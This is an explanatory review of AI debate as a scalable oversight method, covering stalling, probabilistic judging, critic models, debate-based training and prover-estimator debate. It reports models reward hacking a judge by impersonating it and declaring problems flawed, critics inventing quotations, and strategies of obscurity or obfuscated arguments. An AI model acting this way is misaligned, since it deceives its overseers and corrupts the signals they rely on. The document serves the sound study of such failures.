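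The paper's clearest example is a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who wins a board game from a certain position if both sides play well. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve. She and Bob then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the game can be decided in time, and Alice loses the debate. If the game is still going after 100 moves, her claim stands.

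The judge only has to check the rules and count the moves, so the unfinished game works as a certificate of ignorance. The certificate is only as reliable as Bob's play, because a weak player might miss a quick win. Very long games are not a problem as long as Bob can avoid them. Professional games of Go, for example, almost never last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed legal ones with over 10⁴⁷.

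This differs from a fixed credit for "I don't know". Suppose Alice would win with probability *p* if she gave an answer, and the judge would accept her plea of ignorance with probability *h*. She does better by pleading ignorance when *h* is greater than *p*. The value of *h* depends on how hard it is for Bob to show that the question has an answer, so nobody has to choose it in advance. Ideally, *h* is low for easy questions and high for hard ones. But if the judge accepts 80% of such pleas whatever the question, a plea is worth the same as a fixed credit of 0.8.

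*AI safety via debate* describes a balance issue in how debate handles claims of ignorance. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything, though developers would notice this failure because the debaters would keep pleading ignorance. In the opposite failure, one debater gives an answer when they should have admitted ignorance, and the other cannot win by pointing this out. This failure is more dangerous because the result looks like an ordinary settled case, so developers might not notice it.

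### Stalling and unstable debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a debate can fail even if nobody lies. In the model, two debaters know every fact about the world, and each argument reveals one fact. The judge updates their belief correctly on each fact but hears only a fixed number of them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

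Suppose three coins lie under cups, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. All three coins show heads, so the answer is yes. If the judge thinks heads and tails are equally likely, their belief stays at 50% until someone lifts the last cup. Each debater can reveal only two facts, so a debater who answers "yes" can't lift all three cups, and an opponent who answers "50%" wins even if they reveal only irrelevant facts.

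Kovařík and Carey count an answer of 50% as an error because both debaters know the truth. That answer still fairly describes what the judge learned, and an overseer who sees it at least knows the case is unsettled.

A judge with different expectations can be misled more badly. Suppose all three coins show heads, but the judge thinks each had only a 1% chance of doing so. Their belief that the number of heads is odd starts at 3%, rises to 98% after they see the first head, falls to 1% after the second and reaches 100% after the third. If the debate ends after two heads, the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer, and their stated probability doesn't show the problem. Three heads would be extremely rare if the judge were right about the coins, but a judge with mistaken expectations could face such cases often.

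Debaters can also stall by raising points that take longer to answer than to make. In a debate about restaurants, one side might mention a hygiene complaint, and the other side can answer it by showing that the inspector withdrew it. If each complaint takes one turn to raise and three to answer, three complaints use up nine of the opponent's ten turns. The judge then runs out of patience and goes with a first impression, which may be wrong even though every statement was true.

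An advantage for whoever speaks last is a warning sign. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of arguments makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. Overseers use a similar test when they swap two answers to check for position bias. Reversing the order would detect the judge who swings between extremes, but not the one stuck at 50%, who ends there in either order.

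In some debates, the judge can tell when further argument cannot change the verdict. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each side presents its strongest first, each argument can move the judge no further than that side's previous one did. The judge can stop once the side that is behind has too few turns left to catch up.

Kovařík and Carey also mention letting the judge disregard an uninformative debate, a form of overseer abstention. This option gives a debater who is about to lose a reason to stall until the judge gives up. A second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly might help, but it could be harder to judge than the first.

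Stalling also makes it harder to reward justified ignorance. In the board game, Alice is supposed to delay, and the rules limit how she can do it. Ordinary arguments have no such rules, so a judge may struggle to tell whether the question itself takes too long to resolve or a debater is prolonging the argument. In the worst case, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, even the honest debater cannot find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

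### Judges who state probabilities

A judge can state a probability instead of naming a winner. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with human debaters, many of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. One argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations.

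After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability for the right answer (the logarithmic scoring rule), minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who is 90% sure can gain up to 0.47 on average from more evidence, over nine times the penalty for a round. At 99.5%, the maximum average gain is below 0.05, so it is better to stop.

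Each debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to their side. The table shows these scores for several probabilities.

| Judge's probability for Alice's side | Alice's score | Bob's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −2.25 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −3.47 |

The debaters' combined score is highest when the judge remains undecided. If the judge gives Bob's answer a 10% chance, Bob gains 2.32 points by bringing the judge back to 50%, while Alice loses only 0.85. Two debaters who each win half their debates, with the judge 90% confident in the winner, average −1.74. They would average −1 if the judge learned nothing and stayed at 50%. This probably mattered little to the human debaters, whom Michael and colleagues ranked separately for arguing right and wrong answers. But training AI debaters on these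 scores would give both of them an incentive to confuse the judge.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. The probabilities judges stated were fairly well calibrated overall, but the judges were overconfident when most certain. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to correct the mistake. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than a single expert.

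### A critic who can agree

Michael and colleagues assigned one debater to the wrong answer in every debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose a side. One model proposes an answer and the critic says whether it agrees, so the critic doesn't have to invent an objection to a correct answer in order to win. The judge then gives a verdict on the proposed answer alone, which means both debaters can be right, or both wrong.

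The experiments tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of them. The table shows the change in macro-F1 compared with a judge who heard only from the proposer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
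| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The changes in the second and third rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other three rows, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the prompt's wording matters too.

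Elasky and colleagues found that in every pair where the critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic joined the debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the successful pairs were also the most capable. But a developer can easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

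### Training on shares of the vote

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate, with a reward that accounted for the judge's doubt. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticise the solutions, as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and had no answer key.

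The judge read each exchange eight times and voted each time on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward *r* was the share of votes for her, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The judge could not call a draw, but a four-to-four split gave each debater 0.5, as a draw would. The rewards always added to 1, so unlike Michael and colleagues' debaters, Alice and Bob could not both gain by confusing the judge.

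The researchers compared debate with training on the same judge's votes without a critic, and with training on an answer key.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only 2.1 percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run.

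A larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She declared problems flawed, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to Alice's solutions, so some of the delay in exploiting the judge may reflect slower learning.

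Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy but does not change its expected value, because a single vote would give Alice the same reward on average. Vote shares preserve the judge's doubt, but they also reward Bob for creating it. Rewarding only a majority would change this incentive. Suppose a trivial objection turns 20% of votes against a correct solution. Bob's average reward is then 0.2 with vote shares, but only about 0.02 if he has to win a majority of nine votes. Late in training, Bob did complain about ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether numbers should be real or complex, and this sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

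### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues' standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because conceding leaves him with almost no reward. He behaved the same way when openly prompted for the strongest evidence against Alice. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree without losing, but those experiments involved no training, so they do not show whether a critic would still agree after training.

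Length was a bigger problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers then penalised him for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and used bold text. The limit also prevents him from fully explaining a subtle error, so it may cause some of the unsettled cases that a critic is supposed to resolve.

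The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then won votes by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply almost made up for the weaker judge, although she too used capital letters and accusations. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals in their untrained debates.

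In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob improved slowly, despite being able to learn to recognise correct solutions. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for Bob to learn from.

Allowing draws in early runs produced results no better than having no critic. This is only weak evidence against rewarding justified ignorance, where a debater has to defend the claim that the question is too hard.

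The judge's instructions set a fixed verdict for one kind of doubtful solution. A solution counted as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem, a paper or a published competition solution without proving the result in full. Alice could use facts from an ordinary undergraduate degree without proof, and the judge decided what counted as advanced. The rule guards against invented theorems, since a judge without a search tool can't check whether a cited theorem exists. But it also means that a correct answer can lose because it relies on a real theorem without proving it. That probably matters little for competition problems, but it would be a serious drawback in research mathematics, where most proofs cite earlier results.

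In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment with a less favourable outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve nearly all the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

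Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so their critic had more real errors to learn to find. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The findings also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Kenton and colleagues also expect debate training to produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

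### Correct unless someone refutes it

The protocol in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses critics to measure models rather than to train them. An answer counts as correct unless a critic raises an objection that the adjudicators uphold. Because the adjudicators rule only on the objection, a wrong answer still counts as correct if the critic misidentifies the fault.

Marro and colleagues asked eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, to each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models answered each question, and the model that wrote it acted as the critic. This gave 352 questions and 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model. A question counted only if the solution by the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the other models, which left 271 questions and 1,897 pairs. Every question from the four strongest models passed this test,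 but only 8 of the 44 from GPT-3.5 did.

The answering models attempted 1,819 of these pairs, and the critics accepted 1,201 of the answers. A panel of models voted on each objection. The panels unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, and 44 went to human adjudicators because the vote was not unanimous. The answering model won 1,226 times and the critic 671 times. These wins account for all 1,897 pairs, so no case that passed the first test was left unresolved, and the rule for dropping unresolved cases had no effect on these results.

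The resulting ratings agree well with model scores on three established mathematics contests from 2025, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. This is a fairly easy test because there are only eight models, and four of them are far stronger than the rest. Replacing the human adjudicators with language models barely changed the rankings, but people had decided so few of the disputes that it could not have changed them much.

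To estimate how many wrong answers went unrefuted, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, look for contradictions between unrefuted answers to the same question. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.23%), and at least one answer in each of these pairs must be wrong. Contradictions were most common when one answer came from GPT-3.5, at 14.5% to 18.3% of pairs, and occurred in at most 0.4% of pairs between the four strongest models. However, two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other, so strong models that share errors would look reliable on this test.

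GPT-5.4 also agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, even though some models answered few questions correctly themselves. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them, which may be too optimistic. The F1 scores reported with these figures are almost exactly what perfect recall would give, which suggests that the figures cover only objections the critics raised. If so, they show that most objections were sound, but not how many errors the critics missed.

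### The price of obscurity

Under the protocol's obscurity rule, an answer also loses if a critic shows that it is too unclear to check. The answering model cannot avoid the loss by supplying the missing step during the dispute, so it has an incentive to include every step from the start.

Suppose a strong model normally has a 90% chance of winning on a question, but its answer this time is only 30% likely to be right. A clear answer wins 30% of the time. The model could instead write an answer so unclear that adjudicators cannot resolve disputes about its correctness. Dropping the case affects the model's rating about as much as the expected result would, which is 0.9 of a win. If a charge of obscurity succeeds with probability *o*, the unclear answer is worth 0.9 × (1 − *o*), which is more than the clear answer's 0.3 whenever *o* is below two thirds.

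In this example, the model would always gain by being unclear if there were no obscurity rule. The rule removes that gain unless more than a third of unclear answers escape the charge of obscurity, so it has to work most of the time to deter a strong model that can tell when an answer is weak. Marro and colleagues do not report how many of the successful objections were such charges, so their results do not show how well the rule works.

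An honest author can avoid most of the rule's drawbacks by filling the gaps a critic might point to. This doesn't work when a proof depends on a computation too long for the adjudicators to check, as the proof of the Kepler conjecture does.

The critic loses nothing by objecting, because the answering model wins both when the critic accepts its answer and when the adjudicators reject the objection. The critics in this experiment objected to only about a third of the answers, and the panels rejected very few of their objections, but nobody had trained these critics on the outcomes. Bob, who was trained on outcomes, almost stopped conceding.

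An overseer could penalise the critic for each rejected objection, as Chow's rule penalises wrong answers. A larger penalty would prevent more of the trivial objections, but it would also discourage a critic who has found a real error and doubts that the adjudicators will recognise it.

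## Prover-estimator debate

A critic who must point to an error is at a disadvantage when a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a protocol in which the critic only has to say how doubtful each part of the argument is. If neither side can find the flaw, the debater who made the argument gains almost nothing from it.

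### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate is meant to save the judge work. One debater splits a claim into parts, the other picks a part that seems false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one, even though both know it exists.

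Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is very hard to factor. A fast test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a number X, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one to reject could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

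The judge can't reject every argument that one side calls flawed, because a dishonest debater can claim that a long, honest proof contains an error they can't locate. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will nearly always be correct, whether the argument is sound or flawed.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to cause problems in a real debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why a mistake in the proof of the fast test would be easier to find than a factor. But the problem also arose when people debated physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a train on a circular track. The dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and is about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The honest arguments were also long, and the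 judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random check would probably reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be short or so robust that only many errors could overturn it.

### Betting against the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The version of July 2026 works as follows:

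1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how the truth of one part depends on the others.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities labels each part true or false. A rule agreed in advance, such as "all parts must be true", combines these labels into a verdict on the current claim.
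5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After *d* splits, Alice again says in which direction Bob's estimate is wrong, and human judgement settles the last claim.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rounds count down from *d* to 1, and in round *k* Alice receives

*r*ᵏ × *a*ₖ × (*m*ₖ − *p*ₖ).

Here *p*ₖ is Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the random draw makes the claim true and 0 if not. Alice's statement sets *a*ₖ, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The factor *r*ᵏ sets the stakes, which rise as *k* falls because *r* is less than 1.

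The formula gives the profit on a bet at Bob's odds. When Alice says "too low", she in effect buys a contract at price *p*ₖ that pays 1 if the claim turns out true, and when she says "too high", she sells one. But the draw that decides whether the claim counts as true comes from Bob's own estimates for the parts, so in these rounds she profits on average only by exposing a contradiction between those estimates and his estimate for the whole.

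In the last round, human judgement replaces the draw, so Alice receives *a*₀ × (*h* − *p*₀), where *h* is 1 if the human finds the claim true. This rewards her for finding a wrong estimate, even if it is consistent with Bob's other estimates. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this judgement, so Alice cannot tailor it to the dispute.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start for answering the main question correctly. A random draw comes up "yes" with the probability that Bob gave, and she gets *r*ᵈ⁺¹ if it matches her answer. With *r* = 1/4 and two splits, the stakes are 1/64 at the start, then 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. Bob therefore can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later, because he would lose more on the later bets than he gained from the lie. Any predictable error in his estimates gives Alice a profitable bet, although no proper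 scoring rule rewards him for honest ones.

### Ten parts, one of them false

Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

Bob gives the main claim no chance of being true, and each part a 1/10 chance of being false. The table shows what Alice earns if she picks a part and the next step is human judgement.

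| What Alice says about Bob's 90% | Part is true (9 in 10) | Part is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice also gets nothing at the start, because Bob gave her answer no chance. Splitting the chosen range into ten again doesn't help, because Bob then gives each smaller range a 1/100 chance of containing the factor, and she still doesn't know which way to bet.

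Bob's estimates have to depend on one another. If he treated the ten parts as independent, his estimates would imply a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, that all of them are true. That would contradict his estimate of zero for the whole claim, and Alice could gain by saying that estimate is too low. He avoids this by saying that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one.

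The case is unsettled in that nobody has found the flaw in Alice's argument, but she still gains nothing from it. If an answer counted as correct unless someone refuted it, the same argument could win. Prover-estimator debate instead requires Alice, as the prover, to show that the doubts about her argument are misplaced, which she can't do without knowing which parts of it are sound.

This works only if Bob knows about as much as Alice. If she knew which range held the factor and he didn't, she could pick it, call his 90% too high and earn 0.9. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. A stronger prover could find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

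### Arguments that survive small doubts

An honest Alice must be able to overcome unjustified doubts. This is difficult if Bob can reject her whole argument by doubting each part only slightly, so the protocol needs arguments that are stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if

error in the whole ≤ ρ × largest error in any part.

The errors are the differences between Bob's probabilities and the truth. The condition must hold no matter how Bob's doubts about the parts depend on one another.

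Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn and measure how much the conclusion changes. Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of its 12 trials support it, and 8 of them do. At least two of the 8 would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If Bob wants to give the drug no chance of being effective, he can say that two of the 8 are wrong without saying which, so that each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong. He can't make the largest of these chances any smaller, so an error of 1 in the verdict requires an error of at least 1/4 on some trial, which makes ρ equal to 4.

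If only 7 of the 12 trials supported the drug, one mistake would be enough to change the verdict, and ρ would be 7. If a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the 2025 version's definition of stability, which was wrong. The old definition limited Bob's error on each part, given the answers to earlier parts, and required his error on the whole to be smaller than that limit. This leaves out some ways Bob's doubts can depend on one another. Suppose a drug is judged by the majority of three trials, all of which support it, and Bob says that exactly two are wrong without saying which. His estimate for each trial is off by 2/3, but his estimate for the drug is off by 1. Because the error on the whole can be larger than the error on any part even when the trials are unanimous, the corrected definition allows ρ to be greater than 1.

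### What the theorems guarantee

The protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ. The completeness theorem states that if Alice can answer every part of a ρ-stable decomposition correctly, she has a strategy that earns at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If a share γ of questions lacks a stable decomposition and another share γ has parts she can't answer, the guarantee covers at least 1 − 2γ of the questions.

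The drug example shows why Bob cannot gain by lying. Suppose the drug is effective and one split is enough, so the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The table gives Alice's average rewards.

| Bob's strategy | Start | Consistency | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the drug 20%, then is honest about the trials | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
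| Gives the drug 20% and keeps the trials consistent with it | 0.0125 | 0 | at least 0.20 | at least 0.2125 |

In the second row, Bob's honest estimates for the trials imply that the drug works, so his earlier 20% was too low by 0.8, and Alice earns a quarter of that. In the third row, he avoids this loss, but stability means at least one trial's estimate is off by 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2. Alice picks that trial and earns the 0.2 from the human judgement.

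The soundness theorem covers a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

(share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The developer can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller margin requires more computation from Bob. This theorem does not require arguments to be stable, and it holds even if Alice deliberately creates parts that nobody can solve. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions therefore earns at most about 90% of the honest reward if η is small compared with 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹.

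Together, the theorems imply that Alice is nearly always right in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. Suppose the margins are small enough, at most a fraction ε of questions lack a stable decomposition, and at most a fraction ε have parts Alice can't answer. Then she is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of all questions.

The proof of soundness builds Bob through repeated corrections. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a way of betting that is noticeably profitable on average, he adjusts his estimates to reduce her gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a limited number of corrections is enough to eliminate all such bets. But each correction uses the true answers to the parts, which would take too much computation to find. So the theorem proves that a good enough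 Bob exists, without giving a practical way to train one.

### The price of safety

Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations. The proof bounds the size of the program he needs by a constant times

*q* × 2³𐞥 × *n* × *d*² ÷ η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and the program can consult Alice at each step. Going from five parts to ten multiplies this bound by 65,536. A real estimator may need much less, since this is only an upper bound, but the theorem gives useful guarantees only when each claim has few parts.

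The other drawback is that true arguments can lose. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, arranged in ten parts of ten steps each. The developer has set *r* to 1/4. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong. He gives each part a 90% chance of being true and each step 99%, so his estimates are consistent.

Alice knows that every step is right, but the most she can do is pick one and say that 99% is too low, which earns her 0.01. She would have earned 1/64, or about 0.016, if Bob had been honest, so Bob gains by lying despite what she knows.

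The developer could allow this argument by setting *r* to 1/10, but the reward for honesty would fall to 1/1,000. More generally, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. For five rounds of arguments like the one about drug trials, that is about 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. If Bob had to pick one of the 12 trials at random in each round, training would need about 12⁵, or nearly 250,000.

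Stability doesn't reduce the work of checking an argument when every step matters. A proof with 1,024 steps can be split in half ten times, which gives ρ = 2 and *d* = 10. Then ρᵈ is also 1,024, so checking the whole proof would take no more work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisier evidence. This seems sensible, though many practical arguments, such as the case for a plan in which every stage must work, are neither formal proofs nor collections of separate evidence.

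Even with plenty of evidence, somebody has to decide whether the pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell whether just three pieces are independent. The protocol does not check for shared bias, so if all 12 trials of a drug have a bias that the judge cannot see, most of them may support the drug even though it doesn't work.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

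*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler choice. Alice splits her claim and states an answer for each part. If Bob shows that the argument is more sensitive than an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that part.

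In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 8 trials that Alice says support the drug. If the drug is not effective by the agreed rule, at least two of her 8 answers are false, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If his chance is at least 1 ÷ ρ in each round, his chance of catching her over *d* rounds is at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the developer would need about 4,700 debates to be 99% sure of catching a false answer.

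Bob doesn't have to know which parts are false, or even how likely each is to be false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question separately. Prover-estimator debate, by contrast, guarantees only that Alice can't profit on average from lying, and Bob's best strategy depends on hers.

The new protocol still rejects sensitive arguments, even true ones. For example, Alice loses if she says 50 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. Li and colleagues prove that this limit is hard to avoid. If the best decomposition of a question has sensitivity ρ at every split, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to check the answer reliably. The proof assumes the protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, and that no two steps of the argument rest on the same question. A better protocol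 would have to use some further structure in how people judge.

### An early test and published criticism

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated answers to questions about long passages, and larger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained on a Brier score after every batch of debates, and the prover trained with GRPO after every fifth batch.

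Neither debater learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and its prover hardly changed from the original model. Results with the larger models were similar. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimates stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, and argue that scale is not the only cause. Their results don't establish that, since we can't infer much from a prover that barely changed about the strategies successful training would produce. Guan and Hou also say that the experiment does not refute the theory, and that their debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. The estimator learned from true-or-false labels for the parts, which would not be available for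 the hard questions the protocol is meant to handle. The experiment mainly shows that small models have trouble breaking claims into sensible parts, and without such parts neither debater has much to learn from.

The main published criticism comes from Barnes, in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praises the formal work but says that it does not solve the examples she first used to describe the problem, and that the paper's title is a bit misleading. Her aim was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated keeps a protocol from accepting obfuscated arguments, but it also discards honest ones. She also points out that the stability condition excludes any proof in which every step must be right. The corrected definition allows such proofs but makes them resource-intensive, which is little improvement for a long proof.

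Jacob Pfau replied that most people who know about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant, because it limits the problem to honest arguments failing to win. This limit matters for safety because a developer loses less by rejecting a sound argument than by trusting a false one. How much less useful it makes the protocol depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent evidence.

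Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if human judges are consistently biased, for example towards positive-sounding claims. Alice writes the parts and chooses which one the human sees, so she can steer the debate to a claim that the human will misjudge. Bob then loses the final bet if he gives his honest estimate. If he predicts the biased judgement instead, his estimates may contradict one another, and Alice can profit from that. Irving agreed this is a big issue. He suggested that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of consistent human error, but the theorems for this one assume the final judgement is right.
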